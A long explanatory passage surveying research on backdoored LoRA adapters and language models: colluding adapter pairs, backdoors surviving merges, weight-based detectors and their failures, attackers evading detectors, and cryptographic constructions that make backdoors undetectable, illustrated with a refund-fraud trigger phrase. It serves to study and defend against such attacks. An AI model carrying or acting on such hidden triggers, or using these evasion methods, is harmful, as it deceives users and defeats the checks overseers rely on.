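*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports tests of paired adapters on three language models. The models complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests when only one adapter was loaded, but with 80 to 100% of them when both were, depending on the model and on which program judged the answers. The prompts contained no trigger, so loading the second adapter in effect served as one. A hub that examined each file separately would have found two useful adapters, one for mathematics and one for literary style.

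A hub with 100,000 adapters has about 5 billion possible pairs, and checking them all at one second per pair would take a thousand machines 58 days. The number is much smaller in practice because adapters can be combined only if they fit the same base model. Liu and colleagues counted 1,836 LoRA adapters for one popular Llama model, which form about 1.7 million pairs, few enough for a hub to run a quick check on each. But those adapters also form about a billion triples, and 100,000 adapters that all fit the same base would form 167 trillion. Users can also give each adapter a different strength when they combine them, and every setting yields a slightly different model. As with a single file, a quick check of a pair has to be done without knowing the trigger.

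Merging a backdoored adapter with clean ones often leaves the backdoor working. Liu and colleagues merged backdoored adapters with clean adapters for ordinary tasks, using several merging methods. Their payloads included refusing to answer, turning hostile, and complying with harmful requests. On the Llama model with the commonsense questions, the backdoor still worked between 55 and 96% of the time on average, depending on the merging method. On a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and a different kind of trigger, the range was 60 to 83%.

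The merged adapters mostly kept their advertised skill. With Llama, they scored between 81 and 86% on commonsense questions, against 87.5% for the honest adapter alone. They did less well at programming, where the honest adapter solved 43.7% of the problems and the best merged one solved 34.9%, a drop that a careful user might notice. The backdoor was more robust on programming, surviving more than 96% of the time under every merging method. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that other backdoors would behave the same way, and the spread in their figures supports that warning.

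In these experiments the attacker does the merging and uploads the result as a single file, which a hub could at least examine as a whole. When users merge adapters on their own computers, they run a model that no hub has ever held.

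## Detectors that read only the adapter's weights

A hub may be able to detect a backdoored adapter even if it cannot prove that an adapter is clean. If training a backdoor into an adapter changes the numbers in A and B in a recognizable way, a program could look for that change without running the model. It would need no trigger or test inputs, and it could check a ticket classifier and a role-playing adapter in the same way. Lelle computed one weight-based statistic in under a second per adapter on a single processor core, fast enough to process 100,000 adapters in about a day.

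Two groups have reported nearly perfect results with detectors that read only the adapter's weights. The simpler one uses just 20 numbers from each adapter, so a reader can follow everything it does.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues published the first version of this detector in February 2026 and later revised it. The revised version reads only layer 21 of the model. Attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the tokens before it, uses four matrices: the query, key, value and output projections. For each matrix, the detector multiplies B by A to rebuild the update ΔW, then computes five statistics on that update, which makes 20 numbers in all.

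Most of the statistics rest on singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number, and writes the result along another direction. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The multipliers are the singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, and the full list is called the spectrum. An update of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero.

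Finding them doesn't require handling the full table of nearly 17 million entries. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, describe a shortcut, which starts by factoring B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂. The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, while R₁ and R₂ are only 16 by 16. Then

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.

Multiplying by Q₁ and Q₂ᵀ doesn't stretch anything, so the small matrix in the brackets has the same nonzero singular values as the full update.

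The five statistics are:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which measures the overall size of the update
- the energy share, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), the fraction of the total that belongs to the largest singular value
- the spectral entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme entries of ΔW stand out from the rest

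The spectra (4, 3, 2, 1) and (9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) both add up to 10, but the second has 90% of its total in one direction.

| Statistic | Spectrum (4, 3, 2, 1) | Spectrum (9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.48 | 9.02 |
| Energy share | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.28 | 0.43 |

The entropy of the first spectrum is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28. Four equal singular values would give the maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a single nonzero value would give 0.

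Kurtosis depends on the individual entries of ΔW, so the table leaves it out. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A matrix with 100 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has a kurtosis of 1. If 99 entries are 0 and the other is 10, the kurtosis is about 98.

The detector rescales each of the 20 numbers by subtracting its average over a calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation. It then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each rescaled number by a weight and adds the products and a constant to get a total t. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which lies between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses weights that push the scores of known backdoored adapters toward 1 and those of harmless ones toward 0. The detector flags any new adapter that scores above a threshold.

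### A perfect score, and an earlier version without one

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 harmless adapters and 100 backdoored ones. The harmless adapters were trained on public collections of general instructions, mathematics problems, reading questions and programming tasks. Half the backdoored adapters responded to a rare token and half to a phrase or pattern in the text. Examples with the trigger made up 1, 3 or 5% of their training data. The final test used 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters not used in calibration. The detector classified all of them correctly on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

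The first version did slightly worse, correctly classifying 49 of 50 harmless adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones. It covered only a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and it added the four updates together before computing the statistics, so it used five numbers instead of 20. The abstract of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR reports 97% accuracy on 500 adapters with less than 2% false positives. The 97% matches the test on 100 adapters, where one false alarm among 50 harmless adapters is exactly 2%, not less.

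Keeping the four projections separate is sensible, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the signal was spread across them. But the better score is weak evidence that the change helps. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three errors to none, in either direction, about one time in four.

The first version also gives figures for one backdoored adapter that can't all be right. It lists a largest singular value of 8.5 and an energy share of 0.92, so the singular values must add up to about 9.2. But it lists the Frobenius norm as 12.3, and a Frobenius norm can never exceed the sum of the singular values. An error in an illustration doesn't overturn the test results, but it is another reason to want independent replication.

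### Why a backdoor might leave a trace

A benign adapter usually learns many small adjustments, while a backdoor is a single rule to give a particular response when the trigger appears. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that such a simple rule dominates the update and concentrates it in few directions. Pitzalis and colleagues add that a backdoor requires a more drastic change than a new skill because it must override what the model would otherwise have done. Both effects would make the spectrum look more like (9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) than (4, 3, 2, 1).

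Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also looked for the payload in the weights. They took the strongest direction in the update to the Llama model's output projection and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. For each adapter, they recorded the position of the first token from the payload, "HACKED", or 21 if none appeared. Harmless adapters averaged 21.0. Backdoored ones averaged 4.75 when 5% of their training examples carried the trigger, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%. The payload was therefore often close to readable in the weights at the higher rates, but almost never at 1%.

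Research on ordinary fine-tuning supports the idea that weight changes can reveal what a model has learned. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and found that the strongest directions in the difference correspond to newly acquired behaviors. On commercial models, the method revealed what the companies had focused on in fine-tuning, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports that planting a backdoor distorts the directions of an adapter's update relative to the base model, and tests a defense based on this finding against five kinds of attack on three base models.

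But Midjourney prompts are not a backdoor. A strong direction in the weights is evidence that the model learned something forcefully, but what it learned may be harmless. Like a backdoor, an ownership fingerprint is a short rule that ties one input to one response, and so is a made-up word that calls up a drawing style. A harmless ticket classifier trained to answer with one of four labels may also have a fairly simple update. The harmless adapters in these experiments learned ordinary tasks from public collections, so the low false positive rates don't measure how often a detector would flag a fingerprint.

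### Reading every entry

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) keeps almost all the information that the 20-number detector discards. It is a neural network that takes the rebuilt updates as input. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, these are 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, two for each of the 32 layers, or just over a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer condenses them, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or as containing a hidden trigger.

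Training such a network takes many examples, so Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters. The adapters were trained to classify film reviews and news stories, answer questions or follow instructions. The backdoor triggers include rare words such as "cf", fixed sentences, grammatical structures, and text rewritten in a biblical style. Sun and colleagues deliberately included adapters whose backdoors work only some of the time.

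PEFTGuard classified at least 98% of the test adapters correctly for every combination of task and trigger, and 100% for several. It was as accurate on each of seven base models, the largest with 13 billion weights. Trained on only 100 adapters, it reached 97%. On a review-classification task, the best of four earlier detectors scored 88%, compared with 99% for PEFTGuard. On instruction following, the only earlier detector that could handle the task scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

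These results are strong evidence that the weights of many backdoored adapters differ measurably from those of harmless ones. Detection is harder on the hub, because strangers train its adapters in many different ways.

### Unfamiliar adapters

Sun and colleagues tested detectors on some kinds of adapters that were missing from the detectors' training data. A detector trained on adapters of rank 256 scored 96% or better on ranks from 8 to 2048. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters also did well on three close variants of the method, but it scored 50% on a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training.

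The failure on AdaLoRA also shows up in the detector's AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means guessing. On AdaLoRA the AUC was 0.000, so the scores separated the two groups completely but in the wrong direction, with every backdoored adapter scoring lower than every harmless one. A user could have discovered this and reversed the verdicts by testing the detector on labeled AdaLoRA adapters, but without them would have trusted the wrong verdicts.

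Detectors were less accurate on kinds of trigger they had not been trained on. For the news task, Sun and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of the four kinds of trigger and tested it on the other three. The table gives the share of adapters each detector classified correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on grammar | Tested on biblical style |
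|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Rare words | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Grammar | 61% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With one exception, a detector that was almost perfect on the trigger it was trained on was nearly useless on the others. The AUCs were better, between 0.66 and 0.99, so the detectors often still ranked backdoored adapters above harmless ones, but their classification thresholds were wrong for the new triggers. Correcting a threshold requires labeled examples of the new attack, which a hub doesn't have when the attack is unknown.

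Sun and colleagues then trained detectors on three kinds of trigger at once, with a method that pulls adapters of the same class together, and averaged the parameters of three such detectors. The averaged detector correctly classified between 90 and 95% of adapters with the fourth, unseen trigger. This substantial improvement suggests that variety in the training data matters a great deal. But only the trigger was new in this experiment. All the adapters shared a base model and a task, and the backdoored ones also shared a payload, which was to file the story under "World".

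Pitzalis and colleagues propose a rival detector and ran similar comparisons on the same collection. Their detector computes 16 statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, so it keeps more detail than one of the other two detectors and less than the other. When trained on one kind of trigger and tested on another, it reached AUCs between 0.60 and 0.996. Their figures for PEFTGuard match Sun and colleagues' published figures to the third decimal place, so they aren't an independent check on PEFTGuard. To calculate accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test, which a hub's operators would not know.

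They also tried the first, five-number version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Its AUCs ranged from 0.365 to 0.640, even in cases where it had trained on the same attack, which is no better than guessing and far from 97% accuracy. The comparison may be harsh, since the collection supplies only query and value updates while the original method added up four, and the choice of layer 21 came from work on a different Llama model. It is also weak evidence about the revised detector. Still, if a statistic works on the adapters it was developed with and fails on others, the trace it measures probably depends on how the adapters were made.

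Detecting backdoors from weights may also be harder in larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up a multi-year program on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In that program, weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available, but got significantly worse on large, complex ones, where the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Similarly, Lelle's statistic separated backdoored adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights but reached an AUC of only about 0.65 on one with 7 billion. PEFTGuard's results on a model with 13 billion weights are evidence that size alone doesn't defeat every method, although PEFTGuard was trained on labeled adapters for that same model.

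### From a perfect score to a certificate

Suppose the revised 20-number detector gives the engineer's ticket classifier a low score. In testing, the detector made no errors on 50 backdoored adapters and 50 harmless ones. By the rule of three, these results are still compatible with a miss rate of about 6% and a false alarm rate of about 6%. Pooling the results from the three model families would lower both figures to about 2%, but it would treat three separately calibrated detectors as one.

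Even the 6% figure depends on the engineer's adapter resembling the ones in the test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made the backdoored adapters themselves, with two types of trigger and three levels of poisoning, so the 50 adapters in the test probably vary much less than 50 adapters from 50 strangers would. They do not state which ordinary data they trained the backdoored adapters on. If it differed from the harmless adapters' data, the detector may have learned partly to tell the datasets apart. The default adapters also modify only layer 21, the layer that the detector reads, whereas a typical adapter on a hub modifies many layers. When the researchers varied the layer, a combined measure of how well the backdoored and harmless adapters separated ranged from 0.07 at layer 9 to 0.79 at layer 21. Varying the rank between 8 and 32 had much less effect.

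The trace a backdoor leaves also varies with the base model. The most informative statistic differs between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the direction in which backdoored adapters deviate can reverse from one family to another. In an analysis of 2,104 adapters from the three families, an adapter's statistics depended mainly on its family and secondarily on whether it had a backdoor. Screening adapters for a new family therefore requires a labeled set for that family, built by collecting harmless adapters and making backdoored ones. If the supposedly harmless adapters include one with a hidden backdoor, the detector will learn to treat that backdoor as normal. PEFTGuard, from Sun and colleagues, similarly needs a new classifier whenever its input dimensions change.

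More labeled adapters would narrow the error rate, but they would not turn the score into a certificate. The five statistics leave out information that a certificate would need. Take two small updates, where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers that arrive as input:

M₁x = (3x₁, x₂) and M₂x = (3x₂, x₁).

M₁ and M₂ both have singular values 3 and 1, and both contain one 3, one 1 and two zeros, so all five statistics are identical. Now suppose that x₁ is large only when a ticket contains "as agreed at Lindow Quay", while x₂ is large for every ticket. M₁ then responds strongly to the trigger phrase, while M₂ responds strongly to every ticket and only weakly to the phrase itself. A certificate has to cover which inputs an update responds to, but the statistics measure only how strong and how concentrated the update is.

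PEFTGuard reads whole matrices, so it could in principle tell M₁ from M₂. But it doesn't read the base model's weights, which also help determine whether a payload fires. A clean result means only that an adapter looks more like the harmless examples than the backdoored ones, so some ticket could still trigger a refund.

### Attackers who know the detector

All the accuracy figures so far come from backdoored adapters whose makers were not trying to evade the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes attackers will not try to evade it. This is a large assumption because attackers can prepare for a known detector, and a hub that published its screening method would be informing them as well as its users.

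They reply that an attacker who hid the signs in the weights would have a less effective backdoor. This is plausible, because if a backdoor works by being a strong and simple change, making it less conspicuous may also weaken it. But they did not test this claim, and they call robustness against fully adaptive attackers an open problem.

Sun and colleagues ran some tests of this sort on PEFTGuard by altering finished backdoored adapters. Random changes never got an adapter past the detector, even when they were large enough to damage the adapter. Changes designed to evade the detector did get adapters through, but the more adapters passed, the less often the backdoors tended to work. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to give up a lot to evade the detector, though how much varied widely between settings. In one setting, most of the altered adapters passed, did their ordinary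 task as well as before, and kept a backdoor that worked more than half the time on average. That would be enough for the ticket desk fraud, since a customer whose first ticket fails can send another.

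## Backdoors that cannot be found by querying the model

Sun and colleagues attacked one detector, so their results cannot show whether a better detector would have caught the altered adapters. Research on backdoors often goes this way, with a new attack for every new detector. Goldwasser and colleagues instead asked whether a publisher could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find, including tests that nobody has invented yet. They proved that a publisher can do this for tests that run the model and look only at its answers, under an assumption that most of modern cryptography relies on.

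### Backdoor, Activate and the tester's game

Their definitions start from an honest training procedure, Train, which takes labeled examples and returns a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. For the support tickets, let 1 mean "approved refund" and −1 mean anything else. A backdoor is then a pair of programs, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same kind of data as Train and returns a classifier g together with a secret called the backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

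‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x).

The first condition keeps x′ within a fixed distance γ of x, so the fraudster's ticket stays close to the one an honest customer might have sent. The second is that the classifier must answer differently on x′ than on x. This has to hold only on a chosen set of inputs, which here would be the refund requests the classifier normally sends for review. The Lindow Quay adapter roughly fits this definition. Its key is the phrase, and Activate adds the phrase to a ticket.

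Many honest classifiers also change their answers after small changes to their inputs, so the definition is interesting only if flipping answers is also required to be hard for anyone without the key. Vaikuntanathan, one of the four authors, calls this condition power asymmetry in the lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*.

Undetectability amounts to a game. A referee tosses a fair coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and hands the resulting classifier to a tester, who must say which program produced it. A tester who always answers "honest" wins half the time, so only the excess over a half counts. If the tester answers "backdoored" with probability p₁ when that is true and p₀ when it is false, the chance of winning is

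1/2 + (p₁ − p₀)/2.

The backdoor is undetectable if p₁ − p₀ is negligible for every efficient tester. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which works like the length of a key. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible quantity eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1/n raised to any other fixed power. With moderately more computation, the publisher can use a larger n and leave efficient testers with almost no advantage over guessing.

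Whether a tester can detect a backdoor depends heavily on what the tester can see. A black-box tester sends inputs and reads answers, choosing each input based on earlier answers. A white-box tester gets the complete description of the model, including every weight. The white-box tester can also run the model, so a backdoor that survives white-box testing also survives black-box testing, but one that survives black-box testing may still be found by white-box testing. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker tester, who sees only averages such as the accuracy on a dataset. The engineer who ran 2,000 old tickets and looked only at the 95% score was this kind of tester.

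Non-replicability is a separate property. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone make new ones. A trigger phrase such as "as agreed at Lindow Quay" is replicable, because a clerk who notices it in a fraudulent ticket can put it in a ticket of his own. The definition compares two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as time allows. The attacker with these examples must have at most a negligibly better chance than the other of producing a triggered input that isn't among them. The comparison is necessary because either attacker might happen to find an ordinary adversarial example that nobody planted.

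### How a digital signature works

Publishers sign model files so that downloaders can tell who released them. The same tool can sign any message, including a support ticket, and the proof uses it to sign messages.

A signature scheme consists of three programs. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature, a string that depends on the whole message. The third takes the verification key, a message and a purported signature, and accepts or rejects. If the message changes, the verification program rejects the old signature.

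A scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979 lets anyone check a signature without being able to make one. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a manager will later have to answer a question with yes or no. She picks two long random numbers, a for yes and b for no, keeps them secret, and publishes f(a) and f(b). To sign "yes", she reveals a. Anyone can compute f(a) and compare it with the published value, but to forge a "no", someone would have to find a number that f turns into f(b). She can use each pair of numbers for only one answer. Cryptographers later proved that any one-way function can be used to build a scheme that signs any number of messages.

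A forger gets the verification key and may request signatures on any messages he chooses. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of then producing a valid message-signature pair that he was not given.

In practice, the chance of forging a signature is tiny. *Ed25519* (Bernstein, Duif and colleagues, 2017) describes a signature scheme with a security target of 2^128. By the convention of the US standards agency NIST, that means breaking it should take roughly 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, basic operations. At 10^12 operations a second, this would take about 10^19 years, nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. The success probability of the best known attacks is proportional to the square of the effort, so a forger who does a millionth of the work has about a trillionth of the chance of success.

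### Why finding the trigger would mean forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Such signatures can be built from any one-way function, so the result holds if one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but the encryption and signatures that protect online banking also depend on them.

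The idea is to add a signature check to an honest classifier h. The new classifier g treats one part of each input as a possible signature on the rest:

- If the signature is valid, g gives whatever answer the input asks for.
- Otherwise g gives the same answer as h.

The backdoor key is the signing key, which stays with the publisher. The model itself contains only the verification key.

Suppose that some efficient tester could tell g from h by querying. The two classifiers give identical answers to every input without a valid signature, so a tester who never sends a validly signed input can't distinguish them. The advantage p₁ − p₀ is therefore at most the probability that the tester ever sends such an input.

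Such a tester could be used to forge signatures. Someone with the verification key but not the signing key could run the tester on g and check each query it makes. The first query to pass the check would contain a signature made without the signing key. If the tester's advantage were 1%, this procedure would forge a signature at least 1% of the time. An unforgeable scheme allows only a negligible chance of forgery, so no such tester exists.

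The argument holds however the tester picks its queries. They can be random tickets, or they can come from human experts, another language model that writes suspicious prompts, or any future search method. Running more tests barely helps, because each one has about a one in 10^38 chance of finding the backdoor.

This is worse for a checker than the worst-case result of Katz and colleagues, because cryptography lets a publisher generate hard cases together with their solutions and release only the hard cases.

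### Passwords and signatures compared

A backdoor does not need signatures to be undetectable by querying. A classifier that misbehaves only when the input contains one particular random 128-bit string would also defeat every efficient tester who can only query, because the tester would have to guess the string. The signature matters once somebody reads the model or gets hold of a triggered input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that when a single secret value sets off a backdoor, anyone who sees the value once can create many more triggered inputs.

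| What the model checks for | Can an efficient tester find a trigger by querying? | Can a reader of the model produce one? | Can someone who has seen one produce others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random password, stored openly | No | Yes | Yes |
| A random password, stored only as its one-way image f(password) | No | No | Yes |
| A signature on the rest of the input | No | No | No |

The last column matters to a company that catches a fraudster. If the trigger is a password, the company can search old tickets for it and block it from then on. A captured signature lets the company demonstrate the misfiling by resubmitting the ticket, but it can't be used to find or block the fraudster's other tickets because each ticket needs its own signature.

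### Suspicion without a demonstration

Suppose that a hub uses an efficient procedure to certify models by querying them, and that 90% of the honest classifiers it examines get a certificate. Then it must also certify almost exactly 90% of the versions with a signature check, because a noticeable gap between the two rates would let the procedure win the tester's game. An efficient procedure of this kind can avoid false certificates only by certifying practically nothing.

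Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, and they concede that someone who opens the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. One of them, Michael Kim, describes the check in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* as ordinary Python code beside the network, though a neural network can also carry out any such computation in its weights. But the reader finds only the verification key, which can recognize valid signatures but can't make them. The proof covers this case too: even with the full description of g, no efficient procedure can find an input on which g and h differ.

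So a reader may have good reason to suspect a backdoor and still be unable to show a single ticket that the classifier misfiles because of it. The publisher can also offer an innocent explanation, because the same mechanism has legitimate uses. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) attaches a signature check to image classifiers as an attack, and uses the same design to prove ownership, admit only authorized users and trace leaked copies.

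If the reader can locate the verification key, she can also replace it with her own, sign a ticket and see how the edited model responds. This doesn't produce a trigger for the original file, but it is strong evidence of how the original model would respond to a ticket signed by the publisher.

In 2024, researchers studied a backdoor that somebody had hidden in ordinary software, the xz compression library used across Linux systems. The backdoor ran commands only for the holder of a private key, and a post on the security mailing list oss-sec described it as "gated/unreplayable". Researchers could trigger it on test machines by replacing the attacker's key with their own. An engineer had discovered it while investigating why logins had become slow, and nobody had found it by sending it inputs. The tester in the theorem sees only answers, so they would not notice a delay. A check inside a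 neural network might not even cause one, because the network can do the same arithmetic whether or not the signature is valid.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem limits only efficient testers. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible input and would eventually find a valid signature. Better mathematics or hardware could also break a particular signature scheme. For example, a large quantum computer would break Ed25519. Publishers could switch to signatures based on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network with only four layers can check some of these signatures.

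Inputs also need enough room for a signature. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, or 512 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so the signature needs at least 30 tokens. A ticket of up to 2,000 tokens has room for one, but a form that accepts five tokens does not. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an Ed25519 check on the five-token form, although five tokens still allow too many strings for anyone to try them all.

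An input can have room for a signature without hiding it from human readers. In the loan example, the signature can sit in the last digits of numbers that nobody reads closely. In a support ticket, 30 random tokens would look odd to anyone who saw them, so someone could still notice the backdoor in use even if no efficient tester can find it in advance.

The largest assumption is that the publisher can change the model in any way. Kaneko (2026) argues in a single-author preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that someone who only contributes poisoned training data has much less freedom. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for recognizing triggers can affect training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those examples plants the backdoor, then training is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run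 the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well as the attacker's does. It follows that if the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, poisoned labels can't plant the backdoor.

Kaneko tested backdoors in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When reconstructing the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

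This is reassuring about an honest publisher who has trained on a dataset that somebody else poisoned, at least against rules with cryptographic strength. It helps the engineer less, because the defender in the proof needs examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them. An engineer who had 25 tickets containing "as agreed at Lindow Quay", all wrongly marked as approved, could probably spot the phrase without the theorem.

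A malicious publisher faces no such limit, because he can write the weights directly. But an adapter gives him less freedom than the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, which lets him add a new component beside the classifier. A LoRA adapter cannot do that, and their proof doesn't settle whether a rank-16 update could make a fixed language model check signatures. However, Kaneko points to work from 2024 that wrote a secret check directly into a model's weights, so the check doesn't have to be a separate component.

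## Backdoors that cannot be found by reading the weights

A signature check keeps the publisher's key secret, but someone who inspects the weights may notice the check. To prevent this, a publisher needs a backdoor that leaves the weights looking just like an honest publisher's. Since 2022, four groups of researchers have proved that such backdoors exist for certain kinds of network. None of the proofs covers a language model with a LoRA adapter, for reasons that vary by proof.

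### A secret direction in random numbers

Training usually starts from random weights, and some methods leave part of them unchanged. These weights typically follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), but a dishonest publisher can draw them from a distribution that looks the same except along one secret direction.

The inner product ⟨g, s⟩ measures how far a row of weights g points along a direction s. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Anyone who knows s can compute it for every row and see that something is wrong, but everyone else has to find s first. If s has 4,096 entries and only 64 are nonzero, there are more than 10^141 possible sets of nonzero positions.

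The proofs tie detecting a backdoor to a problem that researchers have long tried and failed to solve quickly. They need this link because a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. A computer can alphabetize 100 names in an instant, although there are about 10^158 ways to order them. In the proofs, numbers from the hard problem become weights in a network, so a detector that could recognize the backdoored network would also solve the problem.

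### Random features and lattice problems

The first of these proofs, by Goldwasser and colleagues, concerns networks that use random Fourier features, a learning method from 2007. Such a network has one hidden layer and computes the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

For each hidden unit i, gᵢ is a list of Gaussian random weights and bᵢ is a random shift. Both stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

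A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a turn, since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt). Suppose the publisher has a key k for which every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ lies close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, and so of their sum, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. In weights without a backdoor, the fractional parts of the ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ would be scattered, for example 0.13, 0.82, 0.47 and 0.95. In the planted weights they would all be near one half, for example 0.49, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, but a reader needs k to see this pattern.

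The matching hard problem has the name continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d Gaussian random numbers. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e, with the whole-number part thrown away.

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor at least proportional to √d, and e is a small random error. The solver must decide which case holds. If z kept its whole-number part, the solver could recover s by ordinary statistics. Without that part, each equation is off by an unknown whole number.

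Researchers proved in 2021 that solving CLWE is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of a few starting vectors. For example, (7, 5) and (10, 7) generate a lattice that contains (1, 0), because 5 × (10, 7) − 7 × (7, 5) = (1, 0). This vector is much shorter than either starting vector and easy to find in two dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find vectors close to the shortest, and cryptographers base new encryption standards on that difficulty.

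A spectral detector looks for directions in which the weights vary unusually much, but the secret direction doesn't stand out in this way. Along it, the planted weights follow a bell curve cut into many thin, evenly spaced slices, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. Because the slices are so close together, their overall average and spread are almost the same as for the whole curve. A spectral detector that worked anyway would distinguish sliced Gaussians from whole ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues show would amount to solving the lattice problem. There is also evidence that doesn't depend on cryptography, since researchers have proved that, for closely related problems, any method relying only on averages over the samples needs an enormous number of them.

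The dishonest publisher runs the standard training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A client who demanded proof that every training step was correct would still accept the backdoored network, unless the client also checked where the random numbers came from.

The publisher's advantage over everyone else is less clear. The same key is added to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after can subtract to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises a more basic objection, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their key needs far smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but they did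 not analyze what a determined outsider could compute. If the objection is right, the backdoor is still undetectable, but a fraudster would have no reason to buy the key. The bank gains little from this, because its loan classifier is easy to fool either way.

### Sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one layer of random ReLU units. It relies on sparse PCA, which a later proof for trained networks also uses. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. In the sparse PCA detection problem, a solver receives t samples, each a list of d random numbers, and must distinguish two cases. In the honest case, the samples have variance 1 in every direction. In the planted case, they have variance 1 + θ along one secret direction v with only k nonzero entries.

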